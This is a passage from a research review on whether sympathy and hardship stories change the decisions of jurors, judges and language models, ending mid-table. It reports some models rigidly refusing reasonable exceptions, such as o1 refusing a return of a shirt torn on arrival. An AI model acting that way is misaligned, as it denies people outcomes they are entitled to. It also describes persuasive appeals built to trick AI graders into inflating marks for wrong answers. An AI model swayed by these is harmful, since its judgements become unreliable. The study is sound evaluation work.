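The evidence is firmer for gruesome photographs and similar exhibits. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) starts from earlier findings that such exhibits influence decisions about guilt. But a photograph of a wound can show how an attack happened, so its influence is not necessarily emotional.

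### When remorse backfires

Remorse is a riskier appeal than hardship because a defendant who says he is sorry for what he did implies that he did it, whereas describing a sick child admits nothing. *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse* (Greberman and Berryessa, 2025) points out that remorse can convey empathy and growth, but also guilt, manipulation or selfishness.

Which of these a juror sees probably depends first on the stage of the trial. Before the verdict, an apology undermines a claim of innocence, so a juror who treats it as an admission is responding to evidence, even if it also arouses pity. In 38% of the trials Farrell and Givelber studied, the defendant had refused a plea bargain because he said he was innocent. Such a defendant can hardly apologise for the crime without damaging his defence, but he can still express sorrow for the victim.

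An apology after a conviction concedes little, because guilt has already been decided, but it may bear on the sentence. *Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* gives the usual argument for leniency, that a person who feels the pain of what he has done is less likely to do it again. If that is true, remorse is relevant to any sentence meant to prevent further crime. The article also cites an opposing view, that remorse does not make people see a criminal less harshly.

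The second condition is sincerity. *The Role of Remorse and Gender in Juror Decision Making* reports an experiment on capital sentencing in which participants were more likely to choose life imprisonment than death for defendants who showed sincere remorse. The effect also varied with the participant's gender. Outside an experiment, jurors have to judge whether remorse is sincere, and a defendant facing execution has a strong reason to fake it. Tears that look rehearsed may therefore count against him. Similarly, mock jurors sometimes treat an attractive defendant more harshly if the crime was a swindle that relied on charm.

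Showing no emotion can also count against a defendant. Jurors from capital trials have told interviewers that they expected visible emotion and took its absence for arrogance or a lack of remorse. A frightened or medicated defendant who sits still may unintentionally give that impression.

### What happens when jurors deliberate

Deliberation could weaken the effect of pity, because a juror who wants to acquit a likeable defendant has to give eleven other people a reason. It could also spread one juror's sympathy to the rest. Only 34 of the 206 studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed examined features of deliberation, so there is less evidence on it than on most other parts of a trial.

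It is well established that juries usually reach the verdict most jurors favour on the first ballot. Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that this happened more than 90% of the time. Jurors may have influenced one another before that ballot, but later argument seldom reversed the majority.

Majority influence can greatly enlarge a small effect on individual jurors. Suppose a sad story raises each juror's chance of favouring acquittal from 40% to 50%, and the twelve jurors make up their minds independently. The chance that at least seven favour acquittal then rises from 16% to 39%. If the majority always prevails, a 10-point effect on jurors becomes a 23-point effect on juries.

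In a case with strong evidence of guilt, the same story might raise each juror's chance of favouring acquittal from 5% to 15%, but the chance of a majority for acquittal would still be below 0.1%. So deliberation can amplify the effect of sympathy in a close case and almost eliminate it in a clear one, even if no juror changes another's mind about whether pity should count.

*A Jury of One* cites mock-jury research showing that a minority arguing for acquittal persuades the other jurors more easily than a minority arguing for conviction. This asymmetry favours lenient verdicts whether the minority is moved by pity or by a weakness in the prosecution's case.

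### Why strong evidence leaves less room

Kalven and Zeisel explained the importance of close cases with what became known as the liberation hypothesis. They argued that jurors seldom set out to defy the law, but that uncertain evidence frees them to follow their feelings. In their words, "The sentiment gives direction to the resolution of the evidentiary doubt".

Suppose a juror will convict only if she is at least 90% sure of guilt, and pity for the defendant lowers her confidence by five points. If the evidence alone would make her 92% sure, pity leads her to acquit. If it would make her 99% sure, she still convicts. Pity changes her vote only when the evidence alone would put her just above the 90% threshold.

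Several studies of real trials fit this pattern. For *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, Reskin and Visher interviewed jurors from 38 sexual assault trials and found that extralegal factors mattered mainly when the prosecution's case was weak. Farrell and Givelber describe a study of Georgia death sentences in which the victim's race predicted the sentence only when the evidence was neither very strong nor very weak.

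In Farrell and Givelber's data, juries acquitted in 53% of the cases they considered close and 8% of the others (h = 1.06). This effect size is more than twice that for a clean record, though jurors who had acquitted may have called the case close partly to justify their verdict. The hypothesis also doesn't explain nearly a quarter of the disagreements between judge and jury in Kalven and Zeisel's data, which arose in cases the judge had thought clear.

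The strength of the evidence also affects how well mock-juror results apply to real trials. An experiment using a finely balanced case can show that sympathy can change verdicts, but it will overstate how often this happens if most real cases are clearer. Dane and Wrightsman (1982), in *Effects of Defendants' and Victims' Characteristics on Jurors' Verdicts*, reviewed research on six characteristics, including attractiveness, race and similarity of attitudes. Wistrich and colleagues quote the review's conclusion that it was difficult to say such characteristics were strong enough to override the legal evidence.

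Field research has produced similar findings. In *Rule Departures and Making Law*, Myers found that felony juries largely followed the evidence, with limited departures that reflected concern about the defendant, the victim and the seriousness of the charge. Farrell and Givelber describe another study of real trials, in which the defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect on verdicts, however strong or weak the evidence was.

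Mock trials can also understate the effect of sympathy. Before 1985, most experiments with deliberating juries used written materials, and people respond more strongly to distress they can see than to distress they have to imagine. Mock juries typically had about 30 minutes to deliberate, and nobody's freedom depended on the result. Real jurors may spend days in a courtroom with the defendant and his family, which gives pity more time to develop, but they also know that a mistaken acquittal could put someone else in danger.

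## Does sympathy move a model given the same case as human judges?

Studies of language models and human judges usually use different cases, so any difference in results may come from the cases. The war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn wrote for American federal judges avoids much of this problem, because law students and GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, have now decided it too. The judges tended to favour the more sympathetic defendant and showed no sign of following precedent. The students and GPT-4o tended to follow precedent and showed no sign of favouring the more sympathetic defendant.

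### Two generals and one legal question

Spamann and Klöhn adapted the appeal from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and reproduce the materials in their *Online Appendix* (2026). The defendant is a general who supplied ammunition, fuel and salaried officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The appeal turns on whether the law requires his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution accepts that it was not, so he goes free if the law has this requirement. Otherwise, the conviction stands.

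Each judge read about one of two generals. Ante Horvat is a Croat who has since helped lead a reconciliation commission. In their brief, his lawyers express deep regret for the bloodshed but deny that he is personally responsible for the crimes. Borislav Vuković is a Serb who now chairs a political party and has publicly mocked the tribunal. He told the trial court that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A general's attitude after the war might affect his sentence, but it is irrelevant to what aiding and abetting means.

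Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same appeals chamber. *Vasiljević*, which supports acquittal, described aiding and abetting as help specifically directed at a crime, but only in passing, while explaining a different kind of liability. *Šainović*, which supports conviction, examined that requirement at length and rejected it, though in the case of a commander who had helped members of his own army. A careful lawyer could find a reason to depart from either decision.

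The appeal had four versions, each pairing one of two generals with one of two precedents. The judges worked on tablets that held both sides' briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and the precedent. They had 50 minutes to vote and write a short explanation.

### How the judges voted

The appendix lists the votes of all 32 judges. For three of the votes, the judge's written reasons support the opposite result, apparently because the judge pressed the wrong button. The last column of the table corrects those votes.

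| General | Precedent supports | Recorded votes to uphold the conviction | Corrected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (regretful) | Acquittal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Horvat (regretful) | Conviction | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Acquittal | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Conviction | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

In the recorded votes, 41% of the judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 87% upheld Vuković's. The 45-point gap gives a Cohen's h of 1.00, larger than any of the main effects in *Heart Versus Head*. Precedent made almost no difference. Judges upheld the conviction 61% of the time when precedent supported it and 64% when precedent supported acquittal. Law professors whom Spamann surveyed by email had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant.

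Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics. This is true of all but one judge, who dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over" and upheld Horvat's conviction. The others wrote about the statute, the evidence, policy and precedent, as judges normally do.

The judges' explanations hint at how a feeling about the defendant could influence a legal argument. Five judges discussed *Šainović* in Vuković's case, and all five followed it, including one who conceded that the relevant passage was not binding. Six discussed it in Horvat's case, and three of them declined to follow it. One of those three pointed out that Horvat had not commanded the unit that committed the crimes, which was also true of Vuković. Eleven judges are far too few to establish a pattern, but a legal realist would expect this result when a precedent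 leaves room for argument.

### The students and GPT-4o

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite American law schools who had decided the same appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with the defendant. The two groups also differed in how they consulted the documents and in the kinds of reasons they gave. Spamann and Klöhn concluded that students can't substitute for judges in experiments on legal reasoning.

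Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the four versions to GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, the students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o more than 90%. The judges' recorded votes agreed with the precedent in 16 of 32 cases, the number expected by chance.

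The change of precedent was a positive control. GPT-4o changed its decision when the legal materials changed, so it did not treat the two men alike merely because it gave the same answer to every version of the case.

Posner and Saran also tried to make the model decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes two of their prompts. In one, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in the other, they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The abstract of their paper originally said such prompts had "little success", and a later revision says they had none.

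Asking the model to predict what judges would do tests what it knows about them, and a model that predicts they will follow precedent makes the same mistake as the law professors. Telling it to consider sympathy comes closer to testing whether sympathy can affect its decisions at all. The summary goes too far in suggesting that GPT-4o's formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". Neither prompt changed the formalism, but it could come from the model's training, and further training might change it.

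Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's resemblance to students may mean it is a worse judge, because experienced judges know when a rule would produce a bad result. That argument depends on whether sympathy ought to count. It also assumes that students and judges differ this way in general, which is doubtful. In *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, an experiment with 253 judges on politically charged legal questions, the judges were less influenced by their own cultural values than law students were.

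### How strong is the evidence about judges?

The sample was small, with 32 judges split into four groups of six to eleven. The 45-point gap has a margin of error of about 29 points. Correcting the three mistaken votes reduces the gap to 40 points. Three other judges gave no reasons for their votes, and one of them wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Excluding these three reduces the corrected gap to 33 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the original about 1% of the time, and one at least as large as the 33-point gap about 8% of the time.

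The judges' decisions are reasonable evidence that the defendant mattered, but much weaker evidence that precedent did not. With so few judges, the study could easily have missed an effect even if precedent had raised the conviction rate by 25 or 30 percentage points.

It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. The two generals differ in nationality, politics, later career and remorse. As in *Heart Versus Head*, there is no neutral party, so the gap may reflect hostility towards Vuković more than pity for Horvat. Horvat had also worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian forces, which may have appealed to American judges in particular.

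The seven-country experiment by Spamann et al. used the same appeal and added judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India to the Americans. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), the working paper on the experiment, reports a much smaller effect of sympathy. Among the 299 judges, the rate of upholding the conviction was nine percentage points higher for the unsympathetic general, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Both rates were between about 65% and 90%, so Cohen's h is roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

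The 299 judges include 29 Americans from the first experiment, so even this figure is not independent of the original result. If the gap among those 29 was between 33 and 45 points, the gap among the other 270 was about five or six. This rough calculation suggests that most judges outside the United States treated the two generals similarly.

Precedent had a weak effect in that experiment even though, outside the United States, the researchers added a third and much stronger precedent for acquittal, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling on the same facts. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than those whose precedent supported conviction, and chance could explain the difference. In India, every judge who received it upheld the conviction. Judges in China were an exception. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann,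 2019) analysed them separately and found that they did follow precedent.

GPT-4o responded to sympathy very differently from a small group of American judges, but the larger sample shows that it may differ only slightly from judges elsewhere. The difference on precedent is better supported, because the model followed precedent closely, while precedent barely affected judges in seven countries taken together.

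### How strong is the evidence about the model?

If GPT-4o decides each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times, the 100 decisions show fairly precisely how that model treats those four files. They do not show what a different model would do, or what GPT-4o would do if Horvat's lawyers had written a more moving brief. A statistical test that treats the runs as independent judges will make the result look more general than it is. Researchers need to test more models to learn about models as a group, and more cases to learn about sympathy in general.

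Models also tend to vary less than people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did on average. The study did not test sympathy, but it illustrates why comparing one model with 32 judges is lopsided. The difference between the two generals may have influenced some of the judges as little as it influenced GPT-4o.

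The war-crimes appeal is also an odd case for studying pity. Even the likeable general knowingly supplied men who were massacring civilians, and his brief expresses regret but describes no personal hardship. A model that ignores sympathy here may still respond to a sick child or a borrower about to lose a home.

The model and the judges also read somewhat different material. Norton and Rapoport (2025) report in *Cyber-U* that GPT-4o received summaries of the trial judgment and the statute. The judges had the full documents, which were too long to read in 50 minutes, and several complained about the lack of time. One who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that the result might have been completely different with normal time for review. People in a hurry may rely more on their feelings, so these conditions could explain some of the gap between the judges and the model. But they can't explain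 all of it, because the students were in the same document-heavy experiment and still followed precedent.

GPT-4o may also have seen the case in its training data, and could well have learned the tribunal's answer. The tribunal's successor publishes a case-law database, and one entry, IRMCT's *Specific direction*, sets out the conflict between the earlier rulings. Opinio Juris' *The Arbitrariness of ICTY Jurisprudence (Specific-Direction Style)* (2015) reported at the time that the tribunal's judges had rejected the requirement again in December 2015, by three votes to two.

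If the model had simply repeated the real law from memory, it would have upheld the conviction under both precedents. Its decisions changed with the precedent, so memory of the law does not explain the main result. Memory of the experiment might, because the finding that judges responded to legally irrelevant facts about the defendant has been public since 2016. A model that recognised the two generals could have treated the appeal as a test of impartiality. Researchers could check this by writing a new case with the same structure and different facts.

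### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), uses Klerman and Spamann's car accident case and mainly measures whether a decision-maker follows the rules for choosing between two states' laws. The accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, and the case comes before a court in Wyoming, which has a firm rule for making that choice, or South Dakota, which has a looser standard.

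GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, chose the legally correct outcome every time under both approaches. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. The human judges were less consistent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner said the judges sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. He and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge a judge applying South Dakota's flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

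The experiment also varied how sympathetic the parties were, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. GPT-5 decided every version correctly, so sympathy made no difference to its decisions. But Spamann and Klerman had found no evidence that sympathy affected the human judges in this case, so the result does not show that GPT-5 is less susceptible to sympathy than judges are. It supports the narrower conclusion that some recent models apply a legal rule more consistently than judges do. The war-crimes appeal would be a better test of whether GPT-5 differs from American judges on sympathy, because those judges did respond to the defendant in that case.

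## Do hardship stories change a model's decision when the rules are explicit?

Hardship stories have so far made almost no difference to models' decisions when the rule is as clear as a minimum credit score. Many decisions that an institution might give a model judge are of this kind, and they are simpler than the war-crimes appeal and the car accident, which both required some legal reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from Chun and Elkins, and it is less reassuring for small models and for rules that contain a vague term.

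### Nine cases with known answers

The study has nine cases, three each from lending, triage and grade appeals, and written rules settle all of them. The lending cases are two homeowners, including the mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672, and a small business with a good credit score but debt payments of 45.2% of income, above the 40% limit. In triage, the nurse must put a patient first if blood oxygen is below 92%, heart rate is above 120 or below 50, or the notes record unresponsiveness or new confusion. One patient has an oxygen level of 89% and goes first, while the other two have normal readings and wait. In the grade appeals, one student appeals 48 hours late without documents and another brings a letter from a roommate, and both should lose. The third has a system log showing that an upload failed at the deadline, and should win.

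Six of the nine people should therefore be refused. The other three already qualify, so a plea for mercy can have little effect on their results.

Chun and Elkins wrote the stories at three levels of emotional intensity, each in a fluent and a fragmented style. The most intense fluent version describes weeks of anxiety, days when the writer could not get out of bed, and shame at having to ask for an exception. The fragmented version has the same content in short phrases ("Please help. Very bad time."). Eight models each received every story and matching neutral text 20 times, for a total of 17,280 requests, of which 16,564 produced a valid answer. The experiment ran on one day in February 2026 and cost $5.35, partly because most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B.

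The average drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Drifts in individual cases were also small, so the average was not the result of large opposite effects cancelling out. Among the six cases that should end in refusal, the drift was +0.4 points in two, zero in three and −3.1 in one. The −3.1 came from the case of a patient with breathing trouble but normal readings, whom the models put first slightly less often after a distressing account. In the three deserving cases, the largest shift was −1.6 points.

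More intense stories did not work better either. In an earlier run with six models, the drift was −0.5 points for the mildest stories, −1.9 for the middle level and −0.1 for the strongest. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), which studied how emotional openings affect models' answers more generally, also found that greater intensity added only a modest change. Its results were similar whether people or models had written the emotional text. That is mildly reassuring about Chun and Elkins's stories, which no human readers had rated for how moving they were.

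The interval around the average was calculated as if the 14,618 answers were independent, but 20 runs of one model on one file mostly repeat the same decision. The interval is probably too wide for the nine files themselves, because the calculation treats the ordinary difference between deserving and undeserving applicants as random noise. It is too narrow for conclusions about lending or triage in general, because 20 near-identical decisions about one homeowner are little evidence about the next homeowner, and there are only three lending cases.

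### Removing the help in the prompt

The prompt instructed the models to ignore the hardship stories, and the rules made such stories inadmissible. Each story also appeared in its own labelled block after the facts, and the answer form had a field in which the model listed what it had ignored. Any of these features could explain why the models ignored the stories, so Chun and Elkins removed them in further experiments.

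| What the researchers changed | Drift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main experiment) | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against hardship stories | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Story placed among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Story among the facts and no rule against it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| No field for listing ignored facts | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
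| Answer in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |

For the first check, they changed the label on the story. The original wording labeled it inadmissible and instructed the model not to use it, while the barest version called it only an "applicant statement" and gave no instructions about its use. The drift stayed close to zero, but this result showed little because the lending rules still said that hardship stories did not count.

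For the next experiment, the researchers therefore removed that rule and its equivalents in triage and grading. In half of the files, they also moved the story into the list of facts, next to items such as the credit score and the debt ratio. In those files, a model could no longer skip the story because of its position or because a rule excluded it. The drift was highest there, at +2.4 points.

Chun and Elkins describe this as within their 3-point margin for a negligible effect. The estimate is within that margin, but the interval extends to +5.8, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that a lender would care about. The drift was −0.8 with both the rule and the separate block in place, −0.3 without the rule, +1.1 with the story among the facts, and +2.4 with both changes. Chance could easily produce that order, but so could the rule and the separate block each giving a little protection.

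Even the hardest version was tidier than a real letter. The story was still a labelled entry in a structured file, whereas a borrower might mention a divorce, a lost job and a monthly income in one sentence. The models also still had the numerical rules, so they always had a definite test to apply.

Two of the remaining checks changed the form of the answer. In the first, the researchers let the models answer in prose, because a fixed choice between "approve" and "deny" leaves a model little room to reason its way to leniency. In the second, they stopped asking the models to list the facts they had ignored, to test whether writing that list had kept them to the rules. Neither change made a noticeable difference.

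The models might also have memorised the right answers, since a minimum credit score of 680 and an oxygen limit of 92% are common in textbooks. Chun and Elkins gave three models new cases with unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 and a blood glucose level of 187. Each model decided every case correctly, with and without a story. The published interval for this experiment still runs from −7.3 to +7.7 points, which shows how much pooling different cases inflates the uncertainty.

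The drift was zero in every case for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason at length before answering. Their average drift was −1.4 points only because about 18% of their answers were unusable and the gaps fell unevenly across the cases. Missing answers are a smaller problem in the main experiment, at 4.1% overall, but Mistral-7B had 134 missing answers for neutral files and only 71 for files with a story. Chun and Elkins therefore treat Mistral-7B's result as no more than suggestive.

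Together, the checks make it unlikely that a single line in the prompt explains the result. They are less informative about how small the effect is without the help, because each check's interval extends several points in either direction.

### A vague rule and a weak model

The main experiment was easy for most of the models. In a comparable baseline run, they approved 33.8% of the time, close to the correct rate of three in nine applicants. The four best-known commercial and Chinese models agreed on 99.7% of decisions. Chun and Elkins therefore added three cases meant to have no certain answer.

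In one of these cases, a loan applicant barely met every criterion, with a credit score of exactly 680, but the decision proved certain because all eight models approved the loan every time. The second case was a patient with an oxygen level of exactly 92%, a heart rate of 118 and intermittent confusion. The models disagreed about this patient, putting them first in 74.3% of answers, but the hardship story had no visible effect (−0.6 points, with an interval of about 11 points either way).

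The third case involved a student who had finished 40% of an assignment. The rule required a draft showing "substantial progress", which 40% may or may not satisfy. The approval rate was 8.2 percentage points higher with the hardship story, the largest average shift in any of the experiments, but the interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, its Cohen's h is about 0.2, close to that of the drug-evidence case in *Heart Versus Head*, where judges also had to apply a standard open to interpretation.

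The effect differed sharply between models. Llama-3-8B approved 50 points more often with the story, and Grok 4.1 Fast 36.8 points more often. Those two alone would have produced an average of about 11 points, so some of the other six probably moved slightly against the student. With 20 runs per version, a 50-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Grok's gap could more easily be due to chance, because there were 24 combinations of model and borderline case in which a large gap could have appeared.

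Chun and Elkins reasonably treat the result as a lead for a future study. But it is the only test that combined a verbal standard, a sympathetic applicant and real disagreement, and a single such case is very little evidence that models resist sympathy in general.

The researchers added the immigration cases after reviewers asked for a wider range, and chose five rules with firm thresholds: a family sponsor's income, the deadline for claiming asylum, days of physical presence before naturalisation, a registration window for temporary protection, and the wage for a skilled worker's visa. The average drift was +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1, so this time chance is not a good explanation. The asylum case produced no drift in any model, though its accounts of torture and persecution were the most harrowing material in the study.

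Six of the eight models had no drift in any of the five cases. Mistral-7B moved by −0.2 points and Llama-3-8B by +6.1, so Llama-3-8B accounts for nearly all of the average drift. Its shift was concentrated in the naturalisation case, where drift averaged +2.1 points across all eight models, which implies about 17 points for Llama-3-8B alone.

Llama-3-8B also passed only 45.4% of the positive controls in these cases, so its susceptibility to hardship stories may be part of a general weakness at applying the rule. An institution that picks a small model to save money would still get both faults, and an average over eight models would not reveal either.

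### Stronger stories and a strange flip rate

Ordinary hardship stories might be too weak to change a decision, so Chun and Elkins also ran a pilot with the three stronger types of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not itself tested, wrote 27 texts. Drift was +1.2 points for the purely emotional texts, +0.3 for those that hinted at evidence, and +0.3 for those that relied on authority or social pressure. Overall drift was +0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8.

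The flip rate in this pilot was 43.2%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. At face value, the stronger texts reversed decisions far more often, and almost equally in both directions. Chun and Elkins do not explain the pilot's rate.

Opposite effects could cancel here, because the researchers screened each text to make sure that it argued against the correct answer, which meant approval in the six undeserving cases and refusal in the three deserving ones. If every text had reversed 43% of decisions, approvals would have risen by 43 points in six cases and fallen by 43 in three, for an average drift of about +14 points. The observed drift was +0.6. For real reversals to produce that drift at the same overall rate, the texts would have had to overturn about a third of the decisions in the undeserving cases and nearly two-thirds in the deserving ones, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

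A mistake in matching the answers is a more likely explanation. If the analysis paired each answer with one from a random case instead of the same case, many pairs would disagree because one applicant deserved approval and the other did not. With an approval rate of about 34%, random pairing would make about 45% of pairs disagree (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). The flip rates for the three kinds of text were close to that, between 42% and 48%. This is an inference from the published totals. Results for each case would show whether the answers were mismatched, but the paper gives none for the pilot.

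Even if the flip rate is an error, the screening makes the average drift a poor measure of how well these texts worked. When six texts push one way and three push the other with equal strength, they partly cancel, and the average shows only a third of the effect. So the upper limit of +4.8 points is compatible with each text having moved decisions by about 14 points in the intended direction. The pilot had only five runs per version and is too weak to show that models resist a skilfully written plea.

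### Are people a hundred times more susceptible?

Chun and Elkins conclude that people are roughly 100 times more susceptible than their models, based on an h of 0.003 for the models and a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for humans. However, no people judged the nine cases. Their appendix lists four published sources for the human range.

Two of these sources are meta-analyses of framing, covering 136 and 230 results, with an average effect of about 0.31. The third is a framing experiment in which 72% of people chose a disease-control programme when its results were described as lives saved, and 22% when the same results were described as deaths. The fourth is a meta-analysis of 48 studies of jurors who were told to disregard inadmissible evidence, with effects of 0.30 to 0.45. It is the closest comparison, since the jurors and the models both had to ignore something they had already read. But inadmissible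 evidence, such as an illegally recorded confession, often bears on whether the defendant is guilty, while a borrower's unhappiness has no bearing on whether 672 is less than 680.

The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is nearly zero. At the edge of the models' interval, a drift of −1.7 points corresponds to an h of about 0.04. Since 0.3 is only about eight times that, the data are consistent with any ratio from about eight upwards.

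How hard the cases are probably matters most, since the judges in *Heart Versus Head* faced much closer questions. Loan officers comparing 672 with 680 might hardly respond to a sad story either. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that the comparison is indirect and call a human study on identical cases the most important next step.

Models did worse than people on at least one sympathy-related bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to credit people with better character because someone has wronged them, was larger in models than in people, although prestige influenced the models less. The judgements in this study had no numerical threshold, so it does not contradict the result for loans. It is evidence against using a single ratio to compare models with people.

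### People and models under the same rules

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the same ten short scenarios to 303 Americans recruited online and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each scenario had a simple, explicit policy and a request to depart from it, in six versions. In one scenario, a loan officer must reject applicants with credit scores below 580. The applicant is excellent in every other way and has suffered economic hardship through no fault of their own, with a score between 279 and 579 depending on the version.

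People often made exceptions to the rule, especially when the breach was small. When a family's monthly income was $151 and the limit for immediate food stamps was $150, 79.1% of people approved the benefits. The models mostly refused. Of the 60 combinations of scenario and version, people refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all 60, the Claude models in 58, the Llama models in 55 and the Gemini models in 48.

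The scenario closest to a test of sympathy concerns an airline ticket that the customer may not change. The customer wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father, who is leaving for a holiday, a music festival, major surgery or a hospice, among other reasons. The policy applies regardless of the reason. People refused most often for the holiday and least often for the hospice. This is direct evidence that a sad reason makes people less strict in applying an explicit rule. Models seldom made exceptions in the same setting.

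Pity doesn't explain the whole gap between people and models, though. In another scenario, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3% bought it, a choice that doesn't require feeling sorry for anyone. They treated the limit as a rough guide, while the models generally took it literally.

That literalness casts some doubt on what Chun and Elkins measured. DiSorbo and colleagues describe a shop that accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer whose shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people processed the return, but OpenAI's o1 refused because the shirt was not in its original condition. A model that refuses this customer because it gives no weight to any explanation outside the rule may refuse the borrower with the sick child for the same reason. The positive controls would not reveal this, because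 they change a fact that the rule already mentions.

Further training reduced this strictness much more than prompting did. Asking the models to reason within an ethical theory made little difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. But when the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 50 people's decisions and explanations, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 42.6 to 15.9 points. Models trained on one scenario also became more flexible in others, where the gap was 23.6 points. Their refusals followed the human pattern across the six versions more closely than expected by chance, so they were not just saying yes more often.

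In the airline scenario, people tend to make an exception when the reason is a hospice but not when it is a holiday. Training a model to make sensible exceptions may therefore also make it more easily swayed by sad stories. DiSorbo and colleagues were not trying to separate good judgment about exceptions from susceptibility to sad stories, and their participants were members of the public, who may be more lenient than the staff who apply such policies every day.

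### Unclear policies and newer models

Ordinary business rules are often closer to a vague standard like "substantial progress" than to an exact one like a score of 680. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear parts of Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". Four models, including GPT-5, acted as customer service agents, while another model played the customer with one of ten personalities. The customer's personality made no difference to what the policy allowed, but extraverted and neurotic customers got better results than agreeable ones.

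This fits the idea that irrelevant features of a person matter more when the rule is loose, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of pity. An anxious customer may seem pitiable, but an extraverted one does not, and both may have pressed harder over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The ten customers also differed in age, income and purchase history. Chun and Elkins tested only single requests, so their results don't cover an applicant who keeps pleading after a refusal.

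Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment independently, or run the same nine cases on the larger models released since. Those models are likely to apply a credit threshold at least as reliably as GPT-5 Mini did, but irrelevant details still influence them in other kinds of judging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on model judges and subtracted the changes in verdict expected by chance. The median 2026 model still changed 9.7% of its verdicts, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 14.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests cover many kinds of irrelevant change rather than sympathy in particular, but they give little reason to assume that newer models are free of the problem when the right answer is a matter of judgement.

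## Do pleas for pity raise the marks or rankings a model gives?

It takes a much smaller shift in a model's judgement to change a mark than to overturn a refusal. The mortgage applicant with a credit score of 672 gains nothing unless the model breaks the lender's rule, but a model marking a student's work can add a tenth of a point without breaking any rule, and that may be enough to change a ranking. In the most direct test, however, pleas for pity seldom raised the marks given by the four main models and often lowered them. Those models are now old, and newer ones can become more lenient towards someone who has asked for kindness.

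### A plea added to a wrong solution

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether a persuasive sentence could raise the mark given to a wrong answer. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections of maths problems, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics, and had GPT-4o write a deliberately flawed solution to each. Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence added.

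The sentences used seven kinds of persuasion, none of which changed the mathematics or should have changed the mark. In appeals to pity, the writer stressed their effort or difficult conditions. In appeals to reciprocity, the writer described the care they had taken and hoped for fair treatment in return. In others, the writer claimed that the grader had approved similar work before (consistency), that an expert had checked the solution (authority), that most people agreed with it (majority) or that approving it suited the model's purpose (identity). The seventh kind was flattery.

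The main results cover GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Four models and six collections gave 24 comparisons for each kind of persuasion. The last column of the table averages all 24 published changes, including the decreases.

| Kind of appeal | Comparisons in which the score rose | Average change when it rose | Average change in all 24 |
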